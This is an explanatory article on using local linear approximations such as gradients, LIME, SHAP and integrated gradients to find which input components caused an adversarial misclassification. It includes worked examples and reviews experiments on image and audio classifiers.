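# Finding the cause of an adversarial attack with a local linear approximation of the model

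## Adversarial examples and the question of what caused the error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine and a faintly altered copy, then pointed a phone's camera at the prints. An image-recognition app on the phone labelled the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly.

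When an adversarial example causes an error, investigators want to know which parts of the input produced it. One approach is to approximate the model near that input with a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the input's parts, and use the weights to identify the parts responsible. Each part contributes separately to a weighted sum, whereas the parts interact in a deep network. How well this approach works depends on what an attack does to the model and on what we mean by the cause of an error.

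The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score as its label. Inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score make up the decision boundary between them. An attack starts from an input on the correct side of that boundary and moves it across:

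x′ = x + δ

Here x is the original input, x′ is the attacked input, and the perturbation δ is the difference between them. The attacker wants the model to output a particular wrong label in a targeted attack, and any wrong label in an untargeted one.

The attacker also has to keep δ small, or the result would be a different picture. For images, the usual limit is a maximum change ε to any single pixel. Other limits are possible. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own attack, which can change every pixel slightly, with one by Sharif and colleagues that greatly changed only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames. The size of the perturbation alone does not explain the errors, because models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger.

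### How gradient attacks choose the perturbation

An attacker who knows the model's internals can pick δ with calculus. The loss J(x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true class y. Its gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs in that list. It moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

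x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The basic iterative method (BIM), introduced by Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps instead. After each step, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and recomputes the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also returns to the allowed set after each of its repeated steps, but it can start from a random point in that set. When the limit is a cap per pixel, returning to the set means clipping, so the random start is the main difference from BIM. For a targeted attack, each method changes the input to lower the loss for the label the attacker wants.

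The single-step method, FGSM, is crude but effective. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that it halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at their smallest ε, 2 brightness levels out of 255. For ε below 48, BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, and its finer perturbations left the picture more intact.

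### Why a linear approximation looked promising

That one step along the gradient should be enough is surprising if deep networks are as nonlinear as people tend to assume. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who introduced FGSM, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum, w·x. On the attacked input the score is

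w·x′ = w·x + w·δ

If each component can change by at most ε, the attacker increases the score most by matching the sign of every weight, δ = ε · sign(w). If the input has n components and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one value shifts the score by 0.00007, but changing all of them shifts it by about 10.5 if the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

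Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression is a linear model, so FGSM finds its exact worst-case perturbation under the cap. With ε at 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable, the error rate of a logistic regression separating 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network built from piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits in the full ten-class task. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When that deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity accounted for every such error.

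If this account is right, a linear approximation should be useful for diagnosing an attack as well as for constructing one. In a linear model, the attack's effect is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over the input components, so an investigator who knew the weights and the perturbation could rank the components exactly by their contribution. For FGSM, the weights alone would be enough, because each term equals ε|wᵢ|.

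*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* shows that, to first order, the change in a model's gradient equals the matrix of the model's second derivatives times the change in the input. In a linear model those derivatives are all zero, so the gradient is the same before and after an attack. This is useful if the concern is tampering with the explanation, but it also means that an investigator cannot tell from the weights alone what the attacker did. Finding each input feature's contribution requires multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its value in a reference input, such as a blank image or the unattacked original. The result depends heavily on which reference is chosen.

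There is also evidence against the linear picture as a literal description of deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the model is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding every such piece along a straight line between two inputs. If the 2014 assumption held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same piece, but they found many pieces between the two, typically more than along a random line of the same length. They also tested a weaker version of the assumption, that the pieces might be numerous but have nearly the same slope. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line to the FGSM version by more than 250% on average.

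FGSM probably works well despite such a poor linear approximation because an attacker needs very little from it. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly in a direction that increases the loss. Errors in individual terms do no harm as long as the total crosses the decision boundary. A diagnosis needs the individual terms to be right, or at least in the right order, so the success of gradient attacks is weaker evidence for linear diagnosis than it first appears. However, the 250% figure concerns the gradient at a single point. A surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one, can also be a linear function fitted to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, as in the method called LIME. Such a fit averages over many pieces.

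Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The resulting perturbations reached very similar loss values but lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, and some pointed against the gradient at the original image. Because so many different perturbations would have worked, an investigator cannot tell from the model alone which one the attacker used.

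### Three questions about a suspicious input

In an experiment, both x and x′ are available, and subtracting x from x′ gives δ. In practice, the investigator usually has only x′ and a label that looks wrong, and may not know whether an attack took place, since classifiers also make many mistakes without one. This raises three questions, and a method that answers one may not help with the others.

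1. Was the input attacked? This is detection, and it has a literature of its own, to which *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) belongs. A detector can return a bare yes or no without locating anything.
2. Which components carried the attack? A component is whatever unit the investigator assigns influence to, such as a pixel, an image segment or a sentence. This is the question that local linear approximations are supposed to help with.
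3. Why was the model sensitive to those components? The answer lies in the model and its training, and a list of suspicious pixels does not supply it.

The third question is still open in general. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that no explanation had won wide acceptance after nearly a decade of work. Their candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The overlap does little damage on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their small effects on a target feature add up. The 2014 argument used the same arithmetic, but for pixels instead of internal features. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 hidden units, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and training on attacked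 inputs reduced both. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether training for robustness reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition by proxy. The versions trained to resist attack showed signs of less superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines the same link. The evidence makes superposition a plausible contributor to adversarial vulnerability but does not yet establish it as the explanation.

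The question of what caused the error is ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes most of the trouble in this subject. An explainer is any method that assigns each component an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to one output. Suppose an image has four segments, and the score for "wolf spider" minus the score for "flower" is the sum of the segments' contributions, measured against a blank image. In the original photograph the contributions are +3, −4, −1 and 0. The total is −2, so the model correctly labels the image "flower". An attacker then alters the fourth segment, raising its contribution from 0 to +2.5. The total becomes +0.5, and the label changes to "wolf spider".

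The first segment gives the wrong label its largest support, at +3, but the attacker changed only the fourth. An explainer that ranks the first segment highest therefore describes the model correctly but directs the investigator to the wrong segment. Blanking out segments does not identify the cause either, because blanking out either the first or the fourth restores the label "flower". Using the original photograph as the reference input would identify the fourth segment, since only its contribution has changed, but the investigator usually does not have the original.

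This happens with real networks too. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, confined attacks to one region of an image and found that every explainer they tried also marked pixels outside it. They considered this unsurprising because the network bases its output on the entire image, and untouched pixels can support both the old label and the new one.

### How to test a diagnosis

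Explanations are hard to check because normally nobody knows the right answer. People tend to accept a highlighted region if it looks reasonable. One explainer can't serve as the standard for another either, because explainers often disagree, as Hoedt, Praher and colleagues point out in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022).

Adversarial examples let an experimenter test an explainer against a known cause of error. The experimenter takes an input x that the model classifies correctly and alters known components until the label changes. The experimenter then gives the explainer only the altered input x′ and compares the components it ranks highest with the ones that were changed. Since x and x′ differ only by the perturbation δ, undoing δ restores the label, so δ as a whole caused the change.

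The attack has to be concentrated in part of the input for an explanation to locate it. FGSM shifts almost every pixel by the same amount, so there is no point in asking which pixels it altered. Göpfert and colleagues restricted the attack to a region in advance. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, did not restrict the attack, but afterwards kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five segments where it was largest. They used the cases in which those segments alone still changed the label.

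Jaccard overlap, one of three measures that recur in these tests, compares the set P of components the explainer picked with the set C of components the attacker altered. It divides the number of components in both sets by the number in either, |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|, so a perfect match scores 1. If the attacker altered 100 pixels and the explainer marked 150, including 50 of the altered ones, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. An explainer that marked 400 pixels, including all 100 altered ones, would also score 0.25, because both missing altered pixels and marking unaltered ones lower the score.

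Top-k recovery is the share of the altered components that are among the explainer's k highest-ranked ones. If the attacker altered five segments and two of them are in the top five, recovery is 2/5, or 40%. This figure means little without the chance level, since picking five of 20 segments at random would recover 25% on average. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports overlap for the top one and top three features, and the mean rank of the altered features. A lower mean rank is better, and altered features in places 2, 5 and 11 would have a mean rank of 6.

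The label-flip rate, named by Hoedt and colleagues, suits perturbations that cover the whole input. The experimenter cuts δ into segments, keeps only those in the places the explainer picked, adds them to the original input and checks whether the label changes. If the label changes for 20 of 50 attacked recordings, the rate is 40%. A flip shows that the chosen part of the perturbation was enough by itself to cause the error, but another part might have been enough too.

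It is debatable which baseline is fairest for judging a label-flip rate. Göpfert and colleagues, who measured Jaccard overlap, compared their explainers with random selection. Hoedt and colleagues used a harder baseline, selecting the segments where the perturbation is largest. An investigator could not do this in practice because it requires knowing δ. Still, if those segments flip the label and the same number chosen by the explainer do not, the explainer missed a small set that was sufficient.

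All three measures count a component as correct only if the attacker altered it. In the four-segment example, an explainer that picks the first segment scores zero on all three, even though that segment supports "wolf spider" the most. A low score therefore shows that the explainer failed to locate the attack. A separate test on x′ is needed to tell whether it also misdescribed the model, such as removing the segments it picked and measuring how far the score for the wrong label falls.

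## How a linear approximation is built, with a worked example

An explainer that uses a linear approximation computes attributions either by differentiating the model at the attacked input or by running the model on many altered copies of that input and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs. The two methods can give different attributions for the same model because they measure its response to changes of very different sizes.

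In this section, f is the score for the wrong label minus the score for the right one. The model makes the error when f is positive, so f(x) is negative for the original input and f(x′) is positive for the attacked one. A component with a positive attribution supports the error.

### Differentiating the model at the attacked input

The first-order Taylor expansion replaces f near x′ with the flat surface that touches it there. For a change h to the input,

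f(x′ + h) = f(x′) + ∇f(x′) · h + R(h)

The gradient ∇f(x′) has one entry per input value, and these entries are the surrogate's weights. R(h) is the error of the linear approximation. Setting h = −δ undoes the attack, and the linear approximation then predicts that the score falls by the sum of the terms δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, as in a linear model with those weights.

The error R(h) depends on how quickly the gradient changes. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives a bound from the fact that the exact change in a function is the integral of its gradient along the line from x′ to x′ + h. Suppose the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the gradient has then drifted from its starting value by at most L·t·‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Multiplying by ‖h‖ and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

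|R(h)| ≤ ½ L ‖h‖²

Halving the change cuts this bound to a quarter. However, the gradient of a piecewise linear network jumps at the border between two pieces, so no such L exists there, and in practice the error has to be measured.

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far a linear approximation holds for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers from which a classifier can compute its scores. They moved 1,000 photographs along random directions and recorded the distance at which the encoder's response differed from the linear prediction, in size or direction, by more than a 10% tolerance. The median distance was 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. One grey level is a typical (root-mean-square) pixel change of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. Rounding an image to whole brightness values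 introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels. The weakest FGSM attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried moves each pixel by 2 grey levels, more than six times the largest of those medians.

The approximation is even less accurate in the direction where it predicts the largest response. For a change of about one grey level in that direction, the encoders' output typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

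The linear approximation predicts the sign of a change more reliably than its size. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images that takes one small step along the sign of a gradient. ODIN's score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted one. They also tested DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps just past the nearest decision boundary of the linear version. The first step would change every label if the classifier were linear, but it changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of them across four classifiers. Both tests measured the total effect of a step, so they don't show how accurately the approximation ranks individual components.

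A gradient can also be zero where the support for the error is strongest, because the score has stopped rising. This is called saturation. For example, the score min(1, a + b) rises with a and b until their sum reaches 1, then stays flat. Its gradient is (1, 1) below that point and (0, 0) beyond it. At a = b = 1, a and b have raised the score to its maximum, but an attribution based on the gradient is zero for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 2 but has zero gradient at 2. Using raw scores avoids the saturation caused by converting them to probabilities, but there may be more saturation inside the network.

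### Fitting a weighted sum to many altered copies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. For an image, it works as follows.

1. Divide x′ into d components, usually segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A list z of ones and zeros records which segments are present, so x′ itself is all ones.
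2. Draw many such lists at random. For each one, build an image in which a filler, such as the segment's average colour, replaces every segment marked 0. Run the model on the image and call the output f(z).
3. Give each altered image a weight π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / 2σ²), where D is its distance from x′ and σ is the kernel width. Images closer to x′ count for more.
4. Find the intercept b and the weights β₁, …, β_d that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z) · [f(z) − b − Σ βⱼzⱼ]².
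5. Display the segments with the largest positive weights.

The 2016 paper also caps the number of nonzero weights, which keeps explanations of long texts short.

The software differs from the paper in two ways that matter for diagnosis. Praher and colleagues noted that the code fits an intercept, which the paper leaves out, and that the code measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros rather than between the images. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that π(z) therefore depends only on how many segments are missing. Removing a patch of empty sky counts as the same distance as removing the patch the attacker altered.

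By default, the image version makes 1,000 altered images, keeping or removing each segment with equal probability, and uses a kernel width of 0.25. The distance from the original is one minus the square root of the share of segments still present. An image missing a quarter of its segments gets a weight of 0.87, and one missing half gets 0.50. Garreau and Mardaoui found about 60 segments per photograph on average. With 60 segments, around 30 are removed each time, and a typical run of 1,000 contains no image with more than three-quarters of its segments left. The surrogate is therefore only loosely local, because it mostly describes how the model behaves when half the picture is gone.

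Fidelity measures how well the surrogate fits those altered images. The usual figure is

R² = 1 − (weighted sum of squared errors) / (weighted sum of squared deviations of f from its mean)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate like this, because a model that is very nonlinear even near x′ may have no faithful linear explanation. Some explainers fit a mixture of linear models for this reason. A high R² does not mean the explainer found the attack. In audio tests, Praher and colleagues found that R² was only slightly higher when LIME had picked the altered segment than when it had not.

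Tabular data needs a different definition of a present feature, because a file size or a packet count can't be missing. LIME splits each feature's range into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each, and marks a feature as present if its value falls in the same bin as in x′. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that when the model is linear, LIME's average weights are proportional to the model's partial derivatives. It also found that the kernel width is hard to set. A very wide kernel makes LIME fit one weighted sum to the whole model, and a very narrow one leaves only samples in which every feature is present, so the fit is a constant. At some widths, an important feature got a weight of zero. The bins can also hide an attacker's change. If an attacker changes a feature but its value stays in the same bin, the original and attacked values both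 count as present, so the surrogate treats them as the same.

### SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP keeps LIME's weighted sum and changes the kernel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula in a survey of these methods. If s of the d components are present, the weight is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s components from d. With 20 components, an altered input that keeps just one of them has weight 0.05, and so does one that lacks just one. An input that keeps ten has weight of about 0.000001. SHAP therefore gives individual inputs near either extreme far more influence than those in the middle.

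The formula gives infinite weight to the two combinations in which all or none of the components are present. The surrogate must therefore match the model exactly on x′ and on the reference input, where every component is missing, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on these two inputs. If the fit uses every possible combination, the attributions are the Shapley values of game theory. A component's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, over all orders in which the components could be added. With many components, SHAP has to use a sample of combinations.

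Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by using many gradients instead of one. It follows a straight line from a reference input r to x′ and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (x′ᵢ − rᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from r to x′)

These attributions also add up to f(x′) − f(r). For the saturated score min(1, a + b), with r = (0, 0) and x′ = (1, 1), both partial derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each component gets an attribution of 0.5. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. An investigator who has the original input can use it as r. Every unaltered component then gets exactly zero, because x′ᵢ − rᵢ is zero, and the attributions of the altered components add up to the whole change in score.

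SHAP and integrated gradients can still disagree when they use the same reference. Take the score min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values split the output equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

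LIME's image explanations are close to integrated gradients on simple models. Garreau and Mardaoui summed integrated gradients over each segment and compared the top five segments with LIME's. The Jaccard overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For three large networks on full-sized photographs, it was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with about 0.05 by chance. So the choice of explainer matters more for large networks, which are the kind people want to diagnose.

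### Example 1: an exact approximation with a misleading answer

Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w · x, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5). The original input x = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.35, and the model labels it correctly. The attacker adds 0.1 · sign(w), as in FGSM. The attacked input x′ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0) has a score of +0.05, and the model labels it incorrectly.

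The table gives each component's contribution (its weight times its difference from the reference) for three reference inputs: a blank input of zeros, a uniform grey of 0.25 and the original input.

| Component | Weight | Original value | Attacked value | Contribution from blank | Contribution from grey | Contribution from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
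| 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.025 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.05 |
| Sum | | | | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.40 |

Component 2 made the second-largest contribution to the error when measured from the original, but it appears to be the only component opposing the error when measured from blank. Both columns are correct, because component 2 still lowers the score, but by less than it did before the attack. Removing it from x′ would raise the score from 0.05 to 0.55 and strengthen the error, whereas restoring its original value of 0.6 would lower the score to −0.05 and correct the label.

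The blank reference fails differently on component 4. The attacker reduced this component to zero, so removing it changes nothing, and its contribution measured from blank is zero. A removal-based explainer has trouble with any attack that works by taking something away. With the grey reference, component 4 has the largest contribution, and component 1 seems to oppose the error even though it produced half of the attack's effect.

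None of this comes from approximation error. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a linear model, LIME's weight for a segment converges to the sum, over the segment's pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its filler. With a blank filler, LIME would therefore return the "from blank" column, with an R² of 1. A better fit can't show which components the attacker used, because the fit only measures which components support the wrong label.

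The same issue affects how to read *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), a study of attacks on malware and digit classifiers. The study compared the features an attacker had changed with LIME and SHAP attributions for the attacked input. On average, about 36% of the changed features had attributions that favoured the true label, and the study counted those changes as mistakes by the attacker. By that rule, the change to component 2 in the example would be a mistake, though it was the second most useful change. Even in a linear model, the rule is safe only if the reference value of a changed feature equals its original value. Some of the malware attacks only switched features from 0 to 1, so they should come close to meeting this condition.

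### Removing a segment does not undo the attack

For a segment of a real image, the answers to the two questions usually differ much more than in the example. In a linear model, an attacked segment's contribution relative to blank is the sum of wᵢxᵢ + wᵢδᵢ over its pixels, and the attack added only the wᵢδᵢ terms. Suppose the attack shifts each pixel by 8 grey levels and the segment is mid-grey, at about 128. Blanking the segment then changes its pixels by about 16 times as much as the attack did, so a large drop in the score may reflect what the segment originally showed rather than the attack.

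Using the segment's average colour as the filler makes the change smaller, but LIME can then miss an attack that brightens every pixel in a segment by the same amount. The average rises by that amount too, so the difference between each pixel and its filler stays the same. In a linear model, LIME would give the segment the same weight before and after the attack, even if the brightening caused the error. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warned that the presence or absence of segments can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

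Neither construction therefore matches the size of a typical perturbation, which is a few grey levels. The gradient is accurate for changes of a fraction of a grey level, and removals involve changes of tens of grey levels or more. The label-flip test avoids this mismatch because it uses δ itself, but an investigator doesn't have δ.

### Example 2: either component is enough, or both are necessary

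The second example has two components, each either present or absent, and a score of +0.5 for the wrong label or −0.5 for the right one. Either component alone causes the error in the OR attack, while the error in the AND attack occurs only when both are present. The attacked input contains both components in both attacks.

We fit a weighted sum to all four combinations, counting each equally. A component's weight is then the average output when it is present minus the average when it is absent, which is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for OR and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for AND. The resulting linear approximations are −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ for OR and −0.75 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ for AND.

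| Components present | OR: model | OR: surrogate | AND: model | AND: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Only one | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

Every error is 0.25 in size, so the squared errors over the four combinations sum to 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.75, so R² = 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 0.67, for both attacks. An investigator can't tell the attacks apart from the weights and the fidelity, but removing one component corrects the label only in the AND attack.

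The missing information is in the intercept, which LIME fits but leaves out of the picture it displays. With the intercept included, each surrogate predicts the right sign in every row. SHAP's intercept lacks this information, because its surrogate must match the model when every component is absent. The intercept is therefore −0.5 for both OR and AND, and the two surrogates are identical. With one component present, both predict a score of 0, but the true score is +0.5 for OR and −0.5 for AND.

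Leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time and records the drop in score, does separate the two attacks. Starting from both components present, it gives (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. The OR result is saturation again. On zeros and ones, the OR score is min(1, a + b) − 0.5, so either component alone keeps it at its maximum. Leave-one-out therefore detects that each component is necessary in the AND attack but misses both causes in the OR attack.

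LIME's kernel width determines where its answer falls between these two kinds. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that when LIME weights all samples equally, it gives the Banzhaf value, a component's average effect over all combinations of the others. It also argues, with experiments but no proof, that LIME approaches leave-one-out as the kernel narrows. In the example, narrowing the kernel would push both OR weights towards 0 and both AND weights towards 1. With dozens of segments, LIME's default kernel gives nearly the same answer as equal weighting, since nearly all the altered images lack about half their segments.

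That makes the default better at finding redundant causes, and some evidence suggests this matters. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews so that each decision used at most ten known words, then checked how many of those words an explainer recovered. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

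The drawback is that weights shrink quickly when many components work together. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that if a model responds only when p segments are all present, a wide kernel gives each of them a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). With five segments that is 1/16, even though removing any one of them would stop the response. By symmetry, if any one of the five were enough to trigger the response, each would also get 1/16. A segment with a small weight could therefore be indispensable to the attack, be one of several that are each sufficient, or have little to do with the error.

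One remedy is to remove the top-ranked components after the fit, first one at a time and then together, and check whether the label changes back. In the OR attack, it changes back only when both components are removed. A handful of candidates requires few tests, but a full search requires too many. Sixty segments form 1,770 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly for larger groups.

As in the four-segment example, removal tests can't show which component the attacker added. Sarpong and Commey work through an example with the score x₁x₂, which behaves like the AND attack, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients attributes half of the score to each component when the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is instead (1, 0), as if the original input had already contained component 1, it attributes the whole score to component 2.

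## Images attacked in one region

Göpfert and colleagues tested whether explainers could find attacks confined to one region of a photograph. The classifier under attack was Inception v3. They used crops of 112 photographs they had taken themselves, so none could have been in the network's training data. An algorithm divided each image into regions by colour, regardless of what the objects were. They used BIM to attack up to ten of the largest regions in each image, one at a time, always with "wolf spider" as the target label. They discarded attacks that failed or stalled, which left 608 adversarial examples.

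Attacking several regions of the same photograph is a good design because an explainer that always marks the main object can't score well. The correct answer changes from one attack to the next while the picture looks the same.

The experiment compared three explainers: LIME, the plain gradient, and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network, giving cleaner maps. For LIME, the Jaccard overlap with the attacked region was measured for the top segment, then the top two, and so on up to 20. For the two gradient methods, it was measured for the same number of top-ranked pixels. In each of the 12,160 comparisons, the explainers were ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The mean rank was 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for the plain gradient.

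The plain gradient came last even though BIM follows gradients. The attack uses the gradients at a series of inputs between x and x′, while the explainer uses only the one at x′, which can be quite different. An attack confined to one region also suits LIME, because removing that region removes the whole perturbation.

### A rank is not a score

These ranks show which explainer was best, but not whether any of them was good. Overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 give the ranks 1, 2 and 3, and so do overlaps of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that all three explainers found a substantial part of the attacked region and clearly beat random selection. However, they gave overlap values for only one image, so the typical overlap is unknown. Random selection is also easy to beat, since it gives an overlap of only about 0.03 if the attacked region and the selection each cover 5% of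 the image.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. The study tested heat maps for detectors of AI-generated images, using 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region. These were ordinary edits rather than adversarial attacks. The researchers deleted the area each map highlighted and measured how far the detector's score fell. No map did better than a random one with a detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, but 12 of 17 maps did with a better detector. Even then, the map that located the edits most precisely only matched a blob in the centre of the frame, which uses no information from the detector.

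The comparison by Göpfert and colleagues also favoured LIME because the attacked regions were solid patches, which LIME selects, whereas gradient methods select scattered pixels. The overlap score can understate how well scattered pixels locate an attack. Suppose an attacker alters a patch of 1,000 pixels in an image of 10,000, and a gradient method marks 1,000 pixels, 400 in the patch and 600 elsewhere. The overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25, which looks poor. Yet a person looking at the map would probably find the patch, because the method marked 40% of the pixels inside it and under 7% of those outside.

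The second advantage comes from discarding negative gradients. This can hide part of the attack, because BIM darkens the pixels where the gradient of the wrong label's score is negative.

### Are three segments enough to change the label?

Hoedt and colleagues, who also attacked an audio classifier, tried to make the comparison fairer by averaging each gradient method's attributions over the same segments that LIME used, so that every explainer ranked segments. In preliminary tests, averaging the absolute values worked better than averaging the raw values or only the positive ones. This fits the point about signs, since raw values from brightened and darkened pixels partly cancel.

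The image experiments covered five ImageNet classifiers. The attack was targeted PGD, which started from the original image and aimed for a random wrong label. It succeeded on more than 99% of the 50,000 validation images, and the main explanations cover a tenth of these. The 13 explainers were LIME, three gradient methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients), and nine smoothed versions of those three. The smoothed versions add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps.

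PGD could alter the whole image, so instead of overlap they measured the label-flip rate for the explainer's top three segments. They did this with a four-by-four grid of rectangles and with segments from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels close in colour and position. The table gives these rates in percent for three of the explainers.

| Classifier | LIME, SLIC | Guided backpropagation, SLIC | Plain gradient, SLIC | LIME, rectangles | Guided backpropagation, rectangles | Plain gradient, rectangles |
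|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 49.4 | 40.6 | 28.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 36.2 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 19.4 | 22.8 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

With SLIC segments, LIME had the highest rate on every classifier, even after the fairer treatment of the gradient methods. With rectangles, its lead mostly disappeared. On Inception v3, LIME's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.1%, while smoothed versions of the plain gradient reached around 18%. Smoothing also raised the plain gradient's rate with SLIC segments on that network, to 35–37%, but it usually made guided backpropagation worse.

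Hoedt and colleagues observed that explainers did better on simpler networks. AlexNet, the simplest, had the highest rates, but they also let the attack change each pixel by twice as much on AlexNet as on the other networks. A third of a larger perturbation is more likely to flip a label, regardless of how that third is chosen. The larger perturbation probably isn't the whole reason, though, because VGG16 had the same limit as the three more complex networks and still had higher rates than they did.

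It's also hard to say how bad a rate of 40.9% is, because the other 59.1% may include attacks that no three segments could reproduce, where even a perfect explainer would fail. SLIC produced about 11 segments per image, which gives only about 165 possible sets of three, so one could try them all and find out how often at least one works. That would be the highest rate any explainer could reach.

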